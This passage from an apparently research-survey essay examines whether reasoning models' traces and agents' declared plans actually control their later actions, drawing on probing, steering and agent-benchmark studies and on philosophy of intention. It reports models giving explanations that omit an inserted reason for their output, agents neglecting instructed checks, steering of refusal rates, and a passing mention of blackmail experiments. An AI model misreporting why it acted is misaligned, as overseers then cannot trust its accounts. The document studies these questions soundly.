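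Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so the vector may have changed the decision through the words of the trace. The results therefore don't establish that these traces merely justified decisions the model had already made. The vector flipped more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first. On When2Call, 62% switched to a tool call with reasoning and 29% without it. The trace may have amplified the vector's effect, although a longer output also gave the vector more tokens to act on. A sharper test would be to change only the activations from before the trace, force the model to write its original trace, and check whether the decision still flips.

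### Choosing sentences by where they lead

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tracked how decisions developed during reasoning in four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They studied six behaviours, including refusing harmful requests and siding with a user who was in the wrong. After each sentence of the reasoning trace, they generated ten continuations and counted how many ended in the behaviour.

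Depending on the model and behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to both outcomes within ten complete responses. For those prompts, the activations before the trace did not determine the outcome. The true shares are probably higher, because an outcome with a 5% chance would be absent from all ten responses about 60% of the time.

Kortukov and colleagues then trained probes to predict the behaviour's probability from the activations at the end of each sentence. In 64–91% of cases, the probes correctly identified whether the behaviour was more likely than not. Those cases include sentences from the final answer, where the behaviour is already visible.

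Probes trained only on final answers were worse at predicting behaviour from earlier sentences. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent what they are likely to do separately from what they have already done. This is plausible, but activations during reasoning differ from those during an answer in many ways, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other for reasons unrelated to that separation.

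Probes inside a trace can also detect the next few words instead of a settled choice. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed Qwen3.5-4B, with thinking mode off, just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate on a synthetic reasoning task. The probe identified that candidate 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. On general-knowledge questions, with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, the final answer was easier to decode than the upcoming candidate, so the problem does not affect every probe.

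Kortukov and colleagues steered the model by having it generate several candidate sentences at each step and keeping the one whose probe score most favoured the outcome they wanted. They did not change its activations. In the refusal test, R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally complied with 70% of the requests. Selecting for refusal lowered this to 29%, and selecting for compliance raised it to 90%.

This is evidence that the text controls the behaviour. The researchers used activations to find sentences that led to a given outcome, but they intervened by putting those sentences in the trace. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the features read by the probe cause the behaviour. The chosen sentences may also have stated the decision outright.

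### Changing the first word

The first word of a trace can change the reasoning that follows, even when that word has no bearing on the problem. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) made three distilled R1 models begin their traces with different words, such as "Okay", "Let" or "To". On GSM8K, MATH500 and two years of AIME, the choice of first word changed response length by a factor of up to 5.8 and accuracy by up to 20%. "Okay" and "Alright" tended to produce long traces with checking and backtracking, which usually helped on mathematics.

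One problem was to add 66 and 50 in base 7. R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally began with "First", added the columns, and correctly found that the second column gave a 4 with 1 to carry. It then left the 4 out of its answer, giving 116. When it had to begin with "Okay", it solved the problem by converting to decimal and then by adding the columns, and got the correct answer, 146, both ways.

The same opening, "Okay", led to a wrong answer on a simpler question. Asked for the capital of Greece, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered Athens when its trace began with "The". When the trace began with "Okay", the model went back and forth between Athens and Thessaloniki before choosing Thessaloniki.

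When the models chose their own opening words, they mostly reasoned briefly on the base-7 problems, where checking helped, and at length on the capitals, where checking hurt. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy depends more on superficial wording than on what the problem requires. They trace this to the models' training data, which mixed direct solutions from DeepSeek-V3 with backtracking solutions from R1. "Okay" may therefore work as a label for one kind of training example, and the effect could be weaker in models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

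Kortukov and colleagues give a similar example from the refusal test. A trace that opened with "Okay, so I need to" had a 70% chance of ending in compliance, while one that opened with "Alright, so I need to" had a 40% chance. Each figure comes from only ten continuations, so the difference between seven and four could easily be luck.

### Inserting a reason

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether inserted text could overturn a nearly certain outcome. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that the models almost always included. They then inserted a thought telling the model to leave that item out. The reason was either hostile (Einstein was human, and the model hated humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). The figures give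 the percentage of lists that still included the item:

| Model | No insertion | Hostile reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

Before the trace began, Einstein's inclusion on the list was about as predictable as any tool call in the experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues. Yet a sentence or two of text in the trace was usually enough to remove him. So an outcome can be highly predictable from the prompt and still depend on what the trace contains.

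Asking a model afterwards does not reveal what influenced its output. When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models acknowledged the hostile reason in only 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model, and the plausible reason in 14% to 71%. Otherwise they usually gave another explanation, such as a focus on diversity of fields.

### How both can hold

Of these four studies, only the tool-use experiment gives direct evidence of control by internal states, because it changed the activations and saw the decisions change. The other three changed the text. Their results are compatible, as one can see by splitting the probability of an action according to the plan $s$ that the model writes first:

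$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{action} \mid \text{prompt}, s)$$

The activations before the trace affect the first factor, how likely the model is to write each plan. Inserting text tests how much the second factor varies between plans.

Suppose a prompt leads a model to write "I should call the tool" in 90% of runs and "I should answer directly" in the rest. It then calls the tool 95% of the time after the first sentence and 5% of the time after the second. The overall chance of a tool call is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%, so a probe could usually predict the action before the trace begins. Yet replacing the first sentence with the second would lower the chance of a tool call from 95% to 5%. The sentence would therefore both reflect an existing tendency and affect the action.

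The balance can differ from case to case. If the model called the tool 86% of the time whichever sentence it wrote, a probe would be just as accurate, but the sentence would have no effect.

### Early choices that are not plans

A plan usually means a set of steps towards a result, chosen because they seem likely to work. The word "Okay" describes no steps and has nothing to do with base 7, yet it can determine whether the model checks its addition. So even when an early word or internal state determines how a trace unfolds, that alone does not show that the model has planned the solution.

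Nguyen and colleagues found a clearer case in two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B. Each problem had two chains of equations that began from the same variable, and only one chain led to the variable the model had to find. The training solutions started with the right chain without explaining the choice. The models learned to commit to a chain at the first step with great confidence, even when it was the wrong one. Shuffling the equations could change which chain they picked, although the order had no bearing on which chain was right.

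In another version, each training solution began with a line that listed the variables the target depended on and then named the chain to follow. After this training, Qwen-2.5-0.5B solved 93% of problems on a single attempt and EvoLM-1B solved 80%. The line traces the dependencies back from the target, one variable at a time, so the model can work out which chain is right while writing this plan, without having chosen the chain beforehand.

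### From tool calls to solving problems

The prompt usually contains everything a model needs to decide whether to call a tool, but the answer to a problem with many steps is harder to settle in advance. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen models working through 12 tasks. One task was to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probes predicted the answer no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when they became over 90% accurate. On easier tasks, the probes detected a rough early signal of the answer.

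Even a choice between two options can stay open until near the end of a reasoning trace. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play a repeated game in which it could cooperate or defect. They interrupted the trace after each sentence and measured the probability of each move. The choice typically settled only 98% of the way through. In one trace, a method that translates activations into words produced "exploit" 605 tokens before the model wrote it. A concept can therefore be active early while the decision it bears on is still open.

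A model might still settle on an approach before it knows the answer. Pang and Wang (2026) come closest to testing this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find strings of digits that a given function maps to a given output. The models could work backwards through the function or guess whole strings and check them. For one version, a probe could predict the strategy from the start of the trace, before the model had analysed the function. The other version's training also included functions with only one solution per output, and the probe could predict its strategy only after that analysis.

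The probe had to beat a baseline that accounted for the function and the test set, so it detected more than which function the prompt contained. But Pang and Wang did not change the activations, so the early signal may not control the strategy. The version with the early signal also guessed more often on harder problems, which fits a habit better than a plan suited to the problem.

The results with inserted text also have limits. Leaving Einstein off a list takes one step, and the inserted thought gives the name to omit. Finding two numbers, cubing them and adding the cubes takes several steps, and the model can make a mistake or switch approach at any of them. In the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, handwritten sentences often changed the model's next plan but barely affected what it finally did. A comparable test in mathematics would replace "I'll find the two numbers first"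 with "I'll use the identity for the sum of cubes" and count how often the model was still using the identity when it reached its answer.

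## Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

Abandoned plans are easier to count in agents, which are models that act through tools, because software logs every action they take. If a coding agent writes that it will reproduce a bug before fixing it, the log shows whether it ran a test before editing the code.

Agents carry out a single declared step more reliably than a plan of several steps. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents play simulated poker and found that they reliably made the move they had just announced. The mismatch was between their reasoning and the move they announced.

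### Matching declared steps to the log

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They used four sets of tasks:

- ALFWorld has 134 household chores in a simulated home, such as heating a tomato and throwing it away.
- Mind2Web (1,341 tasks) and WebArena (204) require the model to use websites.
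- SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues from real software projects, which the model must resolve by changing the code.

The model first writes a plan, then works in a generic loop known as ReAct, choosing one action, reading the result and choosing the next. *As Expected?* (2026) calls this a reactive executor. The plan stays in the model's input, but nothing in the loop makes the model follow it. By default, the loop also drops each step's reasoning trace from the input for later steps, so if the model states an intention only in a trace, it can't see that intention when it chooses the next action.

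Afterwards, a program discards any declared steps that don't correspond to an action and searches the log for the rest. A run counts as following its plan only if every remaining step appears in the declared order, though other actions may come in between. In one example, the plan was to carry a pillow to the sofa and then fetch a second one. The agent tried to pick up both pillows at once and checked what it was holding, but it still delivered them one after the other, as planned.

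The figures are the percentage of runs that kept the plan, averaged over three repetitions. Some groups with long plans are very small.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
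| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
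| | Qwen3.6-35B | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

The abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench is well below it. Oota and colleagues attribute the higher rates on WebArena to short plans, which they say average 3.3 to 3.8 steps. But in their detailed results, WebArena plans average 5.1 to 6.7 steps, similar to plans on the other benchmarks. Each model also did better on WebArena than elsewhere at every plan length of four steps or more, so short plans can't be the whole explanation.

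A constant chance of missing each step would produce a decline with length, even if models were no more likely to forget steps in longer plans. If each step appears in its place with probability $q$, a plan of $n$ steps is carried out in full with probability $q^n$. Qwen kept 31.5% of its plans of 4 to 5 steps on Mind2Web. Treating these as 4.5 steps long gives $q \approx 0.77$, which predicts 19% for plans of 6.5 steps. The observed figure for 6 to 7 steps is 17.9%. The same calculation comes within about 7 percentage points of the observed figure in ten of the twelve rows. The exceptions are Qwen and Gemma on ALFWorld, where it predicts 23% and 36% but the observed figures are 9.5% and 4.8%. These are the only two rows where the models clearly get worse at each step as plans grow longer.

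### Plans that were meant to change

The strict rule is unfair to some of the plans. Before writing a plan, the model picks one of four modes:

| Mode | How the plan works |
|---|---|
| Predefined | A fixed list of steps that the model will not change |
| Sequential | One step at a time, with the rest open to revision after each result |
| Hierarchical | Subgoals, each divided into smaller steps |
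| Search | Several competing plans, from which the model picks one |

DeepSeek chose the sequential mode for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks in each repetition. A sequential plan can change after every result, but the program still compares the log with the original steps. An agent that revises such a plan may therefore fail the test even though it is doing what it declared.

Search plans fit the rule even less well. In one, the first path was to take a tomato from the fridge and the second was to take it from the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato there. This was a sensible use of the plan, since no run should have to complete both paths. However, the agent failed to finish, because it then spent 16 actions on the microwave and the tomato and never went to the garbage can.

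Predefined plans are a fairer test because the agent has declared that it won't revise them. DeepSeek and Qwen each wrote at least 60 such plans per repetition on Mind2Web and SWE-bench, and followed between 26% and 30% of them. So the gap between declared plans and actions doesn't come only from plans that allow changes.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain, however. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71 of them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the program's agreement with each of them was slightly lower. A figure such as 23.7% therefore depends heavily on the rule used to decide whether a run kept its plan.

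### What enforcing a plan adds

Oota and colleagues also built a separate executor for each mode, so that software controlled the order of the steps. They report that this raised DeepSeek's success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Those gains come from two different modes, search on ALFWorld and hierarchical on SWE-bench, each the best of the four after the researchers had run them all on the same tasks. The other results give a fuller picture (success in per cent):

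| Method | DeepSeek, ALFWorld | DeepSeek, SWE-bench | Qwen, ALFWorld | Qwen, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic loop, no plan | 44.0 | 38.4 | 53.5 | 17.9 |
| Generic loop with a plan | 48.0 | 36.0 | 54.0 | 22.3 |
| Best of three loop runs, chosen by a judge | 52.6 | 41.0 | 66.4 | 30.4 |
| Predefined plan, enforced | 55.6 | 37.2 | 55.0 | 30.3 |
| Sequential plan, enforced | 63.3 | 39.5 | 66.2 | 23.9 |
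| Hierarchical plan, enforced | 84.0 | 44.2 | 71.4 | 33.0 |
| Search, enforced | 91.8 | 40.0 | 79.6 | 29.6 |
| Mode chosen by the model, enforced | 72.1 | 41.5 | 66.7 | 31.3 |

For each task, the search executor carries out about three candidate plans, each from a fresh start, and a language model judge picks the most promising run without knowing which ones succeeded. To measure the value of the extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran the generic loop three times without a plan and had the same judge pick a run. DeepSeek then reached 52.6% on ALFWorld. A perfect judge would have raised this to 60.0%, so extra attempts explain at most a third of the 48-point advantage that search had over a single run without a plan.

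Repeated runs explain more of the gain for Qwen. On ALFWorld, a perfect judge choosing among its three loop runs would have reached 75.8%, close to the 79.6% for search. On SWE-bench, three runs with the real judge raised the score from 17.9% to 30.4%, compared with the best result of 33.0%. For DeepSeek on SWE-bench, about half of the hierarchical mode's gain over the loop without a plan, roughly 3 points, remains after this comparison.

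Something other than enforcement could explain the remaining advantage. The candidates in search follow different plans, whereas the three loop runs had no plan and may have repeated the same mistake. The hierarchical executor also makes more model calls than the loop, to divide up the task and coordinate the parts. Oota and colleagues point out that more computation doesn't always help, since search solved more tasks than the hierarchical mode on ALFWorld while using fewer tokens. A sharper test would give the search plans to the generic loop, run each one, and let the same judge choose. Any remaining difference would then be due to the executor.

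Enforcing a fixed plan, which is closer to carrying out a declared plan, has mixed effects. On ALFWorld, it added 7.6 points for DeepSeek and 1.0 for Qwen compared with the loop that had a plan. Gemma gained much more, rising from 15.3% to 51.5%, but it scored only 11.2% with the loop alone, so the executor may have fixed a more basic difficulty with the loop. On WebArena, enforcing the plan lowered DeepSeek's success from 47.2% to 37.2%.

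Models also showed no measurable skill at choosing a mode for a particular task. When Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, the model's expected success stayed about the same.

### Completion is not success

Following a plan in order, completing it and solving the task do not always go together. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed every step of its sequential plans and solved 63% of the tasks. With hierarchical plans, it completed every step in only 37% of the tasks but solved 84%. The hierarchical plans averaged 13 steps, while expert demonstrations averaged 4 to 9, depending on the type of task, so many of the unfinished steps were probably unnecessary.

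The contrast is greater on SWE-bench. DeepSeek's hierarchical plans averaged nearly 14 steps, of which it completed two, and it finished the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks. Hierarchical planning was still its most successful mode. The gain from 36% to 44% therefore can't be due to completing more of its declared plan, but may come from dividing up the work or from the extra calls.

Better-looking plans did not lead to more success either. A language model rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next, and the correlation between its ratings and success was never above 0.18.

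### Commitments in a strategy game

The notes an agent writes to itself during a task are more specific than a plan written at the start, because the agent already knows its situation. In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), models played full games of *Civilization VI*, in which players build cities and compete with rivals. Some games lasted more than 300 turns. Each agent had instructions to keep a diary that included concrete actions for the next 5 to 10 turns. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the commitments from a selection of diary entries and checked whether the agent had carried them out.

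If the agent carried out $Y$ of $N$ commitments in full and $P$ in part within ten turns, its score is

$$\text{RAG@10} = \frac{Y + 0.5P}{N}$$

Andrews and colleagues repeated the calculation for 5 and 20 turns (scores in per cent, from games played in April 2026):

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.6 | 48.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.9 |
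| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| All three | 40.8 | 57.7 | 63.4 |

After 20 turns, the agents had fully carried out 54% of their commitments and partly carried out 18%. Doubling the window from 10 to 20 turns added only 5.7 points overall, so delay doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

The labels look reliable, since a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 92. But the sample is small, with 142 commitments from 13 games. The confidence intervals for the three models overlap, and the researchers did not select the diary entries at random, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

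Andrews and colleagues caution that the score does not distinguish poor follow-through from sensible replanning. One missed commitment was to found a second city, which an agent might rightly abandon if an enemy appeared at the site. Another was to check the rivals' progress towards victory. The agent can do this with one tool call on any turn, so a change in the game is less likely to justify skipping it.

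In the logs, agents often seem to have neglected this check. Their instructions recommended it every 20 turns, but the agents checked only once every 30 to 75. In all 20 games the agents lost, a check would have revealed the winning rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. In 8 of those games, the agent did not check during the last 20 turns. It is unknown whether checking would have prevented these losses.

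### Plans written by someone else

Many coding agents receive a plan in their instructions instead of writing one. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model read files, edit code and run tests. The runs used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

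Their measure gives partial credit, unlike the all-or-nothing rule that Oota and colleagues used. It combines three fractions:

- Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run.
- Order is the share of planned phases whose first appearances can be arranged in a sequence that follows the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or not, and falls below 1 when the agent adds others.

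$$\text{compliance} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

Suppose an agent reproduces the bug before it looks through the code, then patches and validates. Its coverage and fidelity are 1 and its order is 3/4, so its compliance is 0.91. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has coverage and order scores of 1/2, but its compliance is still 0.63. Both runs would fail under the strict rule, so high scores here are compatible with the low percentages from Oota and colleagues. The broad phases are also easier to recognise than particular steps. Two researchers and the automatic labels agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 320 actions.

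Removing the standard plan lowered success for all four models. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which went through most of the same phases without instructions. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, even though they had followed the plan less closely. A plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't follow it exactly.

Liu and colleagues also found that a plan with a missing phase was worse than no plan. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug by default. When the plan listed every phase except reproduction, they did so less consistently and solved fewer issues. The incomplete plan seems to have suppressed this useful behavior.

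The strength of this result varies by model and phase. Removing the validation phase hurt GPT-5 mini badly but DeepSeek-V3 only slightly. DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence about planning, because without the reproduction phase it wrote malformed tool calls on 349 issues, which ended many of the runs. It did the same on 413 issues when the only change to the plan was an added summary at the end.

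Agents sometimes departed from a plan that conflicted with their usual behavior. When instructed to write the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new order, and its success hardly changed after accounting for random variation between runs.

These supplied plans helped more consistently than the plans that models wrote for themselves in the experiments by Oota and colleagues, where adding a plan to the generic loop changed success by between −2.4 and +4.4 points for DeepSeek and Qwen on ALFWorld and SWE-bench. This may be because a supplied plan adds developers' experience, while a model's own plan contains only what the model could have worked out along the way. The standard plan is also less specific, so it is less likely to need changing than a plan that names particular files or objects before the model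 has looked at them. However, the two studies used different models and software, so they don't isolate the effect of who wrote the plan.

### Reminders

If agents drop a plan because it is far back in a long input, repeating it should help. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan after every five steps, and all four models succeeded more often. They observed that reminded agents were less likely to drift into tasks such as exploring unrelated directories.

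But compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three models. The reminders must have helped those three in some way that the score doesn't measure, perhaps by keeping the agent's attention on the bug within each phase.

Reminders on a fixed schedule will sometimes arrive when the agent doesn't need them. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) proposes a separate memory agent that records information such as open subgoals and earlier attempts, and decides at regular intervals whether a reminder would be useful. This record matters most when the software shortens or summarises a long history, because the agent's input may then no longer include the plan.

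Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, reports that removing the stored plan in one game raised the rate at which the agent abandoned its plan from 0 to 1. But the agent without the store never saw the plan that the software scored it against, so the result mainly confirms that an agent doesn't follow a plan it can't read. None of the agents completed a level.

### Forgetting and revising

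An agent can also follow a plan for too long. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) describes an agent that ships an order according to a stored plan after the requirement behind the plan has changed. The agent has access to the new requirement but doesn't connect it with the plan. The paper proposes recording which version of each fact a plan relied on and replanning when any of those facts changes. With these records, an existing checker caught 30 out of 30 such conflicts, up from none.

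The same records could help distinguish revising a plan from forgetting it. If a fact the plan relied on has changed, the agent may well have revised the plan. If nothing has changed and the agent returns to the plan after a reminder, forgetting is the better explanation. None of the three main studies makes this distinction, so their figures combine the two.

An agent may also change its plan while still pursuing the same goal. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3, planned and built browser games from written specifications. The runs averaged about 1,000 model calls, and the development logs show that the agents rarely lost track of the goal.

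### What outside feedback changes

A departure from a declared plan is weaker evidence of a premature switch in an agent's log than in a mathematics trace. An agent looking for a tomato in ALFWorld writes its plan before it knows where the tomato is. If it finds the fridge empty, it has a good reason to abandon its first path, and under the ratio rule from search theory, such evidence can justify a switch. In a mathematics trace, the model has the whole problem from the start and learns anything further only from its own working, so it often has no such evidence when it abandons a subgoal.

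Feedback can also expose mistakes that would go unnoticed in a reasoning trace. The model that miscounted the 4s in a book's page numbers received no signal that anything was wrong, whereas a coding agent receives one when its patch fails a test. But each result adds text to the input, such as error messages and file contents, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this weakens the plan's influence in long runs.

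Feedback from a test can mislead an agent if the test is wrong. Liu and colleagues examined issues that agents resolved without a plan but not with the standard one. When following the plan, the agents wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then repeatedly tried patches that failed. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug, though they may have seen some of the fixes in training.

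## What it takes to read a trace as goal-directed

A person who says "I'll find the two numbers first" usually intends to do so, and a listener can expect them to try. A model can write the same sentence simply because such sentences are common in its training text. Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked what an intention involves besides the words, and their answers suggest ways to test whether a subgoal stated in a trace works like an intention.

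### Intentions that resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which people make in advance and fill in as they go. In a later summary, *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Someone with this intention must still decide how to get to the airport. A plan to meet a friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine, leaving a cab or the bus. Intentions therefore shape later planning by giving a person problems to solve and by excluding conflicting options.

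For Bratman, resistance to reconsideration is part of what makes something an intention. Someone who has decided to go to the theatre doesn't normally reopen the question unless something relevant changes, and sometimes not even then. Suppose the tickets cost more than expected, and a fresh comparison would now favour a piano concert. Making that comparison takes time and may disturb other plans. If those drawbacks outweigh the benefit of switching, it is better to go ahead with the theatre. People seldom calculate this, so Bratman judges their habits of reconsidering by the long-run results. But a person who comes to believe that the plan is impossible has to reconsider it.

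The ratio rule from search theory leaves out the effort of comparing two approaches. A model has to use tokens to compare them, which is another reason for it to stay with its current approach when little has changed.

Donald Davidson, whom Bratman quotes, instead compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems best at present, which would make it easier to drop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) describes another view, held by Michael Thompson among others, on which intending to do something means already being on the way to doing it. This view is easier to apply to a trace because it doesn't require positing a separate mental state. But it has trouble accounting for mistakes, such as when someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route takes a wrong turn. The same difficulty arises when a model plans to count every 4 in a book's page numbers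 and misses one, since its steps no longer lead to the result it announced.

### Goals kept until achieved or impossible

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, gave a formal definition that can also serve as a specification for artificial agents. It rests on the idea of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal if:

- it has the goal that something will become true, and believes that it is not true yet;
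- it keeps the goal at least until it believes either that the goal has come true or that it never will.

Cohen and Levesque define intending an action as having a persistent goal of doing it while believing that one is about to do it. The belief excludes doing it by accident. According to the survey page *Cohen and Levesque – intention* (1994), they wanted a theory of intention to have seven properties. Among these are that agents believe their intentions are possible, look for ways to achieve them, avoid adopting conflicting ones, and tend to try again when an attempt fails.

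The definition of a persistent goal is too strict for many subgoals. In the invented trace about the sum of two cubes, a model with a persistent goal of finding the two numbers would keep looking for them even after the identity had given the answer, 370. Cohen and Levesque also define goals that depend on a reason, which an agent can drop once it believes the reason no longer holds. Most subgoals in a trace are of this kind, because they are only a means to the answer.

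### Bold and cautious agents

How readily an agent should reconsider its plan depends on its environment. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent earns points by reaching them before they vanish. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and how long the agent took to plan.

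Bold agents did better when planning took time and the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time checking plans that were still good. Cautious agents noticed sooner that a target had gone or a better one had appeared, so they did better when the world changed quickly.

A small calculation shows why the better policy changes. Suppose a hole is ten moves away, each move takes one unit of time, and each round of planning takes a quarter of a unit. The bold agent plans once and makes all ten moves, so every attempt takes 10.25 units. The cautious agent plans before every move and gives up when it sees that the hole has gone. If the hole vanishes with probability $\lambda$ during each move, the cautious agent's expected time is

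$$1.25 \times \frac{1 - (1-\lambda)^{10}}{\lambda}$$

This comes to about 12 units when $\lambda$ = 1%, so the bold agent is faster, and about 8.1 when $\lambda$ = 10%, so the cautious agent is faster. Both agents reach the hole in time equally often per attempt, so the faster one scores more. They break even when $\lambda$ is about 4.5%.

A mathematics problem doesn't change while a model works on it, which favours boldness, but the model does learn more about the problem as it goes. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reconsidered in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. The nearest equivalent in a trace is reconsidering only when a check fails or an equation turns out to have no solution.

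### Three tests for a stated subgoal

These theories suggest three questions about a model's stated subgoal. Answering each one requires an experiment, because a single trace can't show what the model would have done otherwise.

| Test | Evidence for a pass | Evidence for a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Influence: does stating the subgoal change later steps? | The model works towards the result more often than when the statement is replaced, and avoids steps that conflict with it | The model takes the same steps either way, or changes only its next sentence |
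| Return: does the model come back to the subgoal after an interruption? | The model resumes the subgoal, and tries another way if its first attempt fails | The model is no more likely to resume than if it had never stated the subgoal |
| Reasons: does the model drop the subgoal for a reason? | The model usually keeps the subgoal until it is achieved, impossible, no longer needed or clearly a worse bet than another approach | The model drops achievable and impossible subgoals equally often, or keeps pursuing one that its own working has ruled out |

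Resampling can test whether a subgoal influences later steps, but almost any text changes what a model writes next. Even the opening word "Okay" can change whether it checks its work. The comparison should therefore test whether the later steps serve that particular subgoal. In the cubes problem, an experimenter could replace "I'll find the two numbers first" with a plan to use the identity, then count how often the model solves the quadratic. The experimenter would also need to resample until the subgoal stopped reappearing, as Macar and colleagues did.

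To test whether a model returns to an interrupted goal, an experimenter could let it announce that it will find the two numbers, stop it after the discriminant, and insert an unrelated calculation or an error message from a tool. The model might resume the quadratic just because the half-finished work is still in the input, so a control should keep that work and remove only the announcement. If the model resumed the quadratic in 60 of 100 runs with the announcement and 45 of 100 without it, the announcement would account for 15 percentage points.

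Whether a model returns to a subgoal is weaker evidence of how firmly it held that subgoal if the model switched away on its own. Qwen3-8B seldom resumed the subgoals it abandoned in *ARBOR*'s puzzles, but it may have had good reason to leave some of them. A failure to return is also weak evidence if software had cut the plan from the agent's input.

Testing whether a model drops subgoals for a reason requires subgoals that are alike except that some are impossible. For example, two whole numbers that add up to 10 can multiply to 21 but not to 22. If a model dropped the search for whole numbers in 80% of runs with 22 and in 10% with 21, its behaviour would depend on whether the subgoal could succeed. If it dropped the search in 30% of runs with either number, it would fail the test. GPT-oss-120B came close to the second pattern in the game of yes-or-no questions, where it left branches about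 as often after a yes as after a no.

The experimenter should change the facts of the problem rather than rely on the model's explanation. When Hao and colleagues inserted a reason into a trace and later asked about the result, models often gave a different reason. Some switches may happen without any reconsideration. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's account needs a further norm, mainly for people who abandon plans without reconsidering them. Similarly, in the 24 Game traces, Qwen3-8B tended to leave branches at steps it had never checked.

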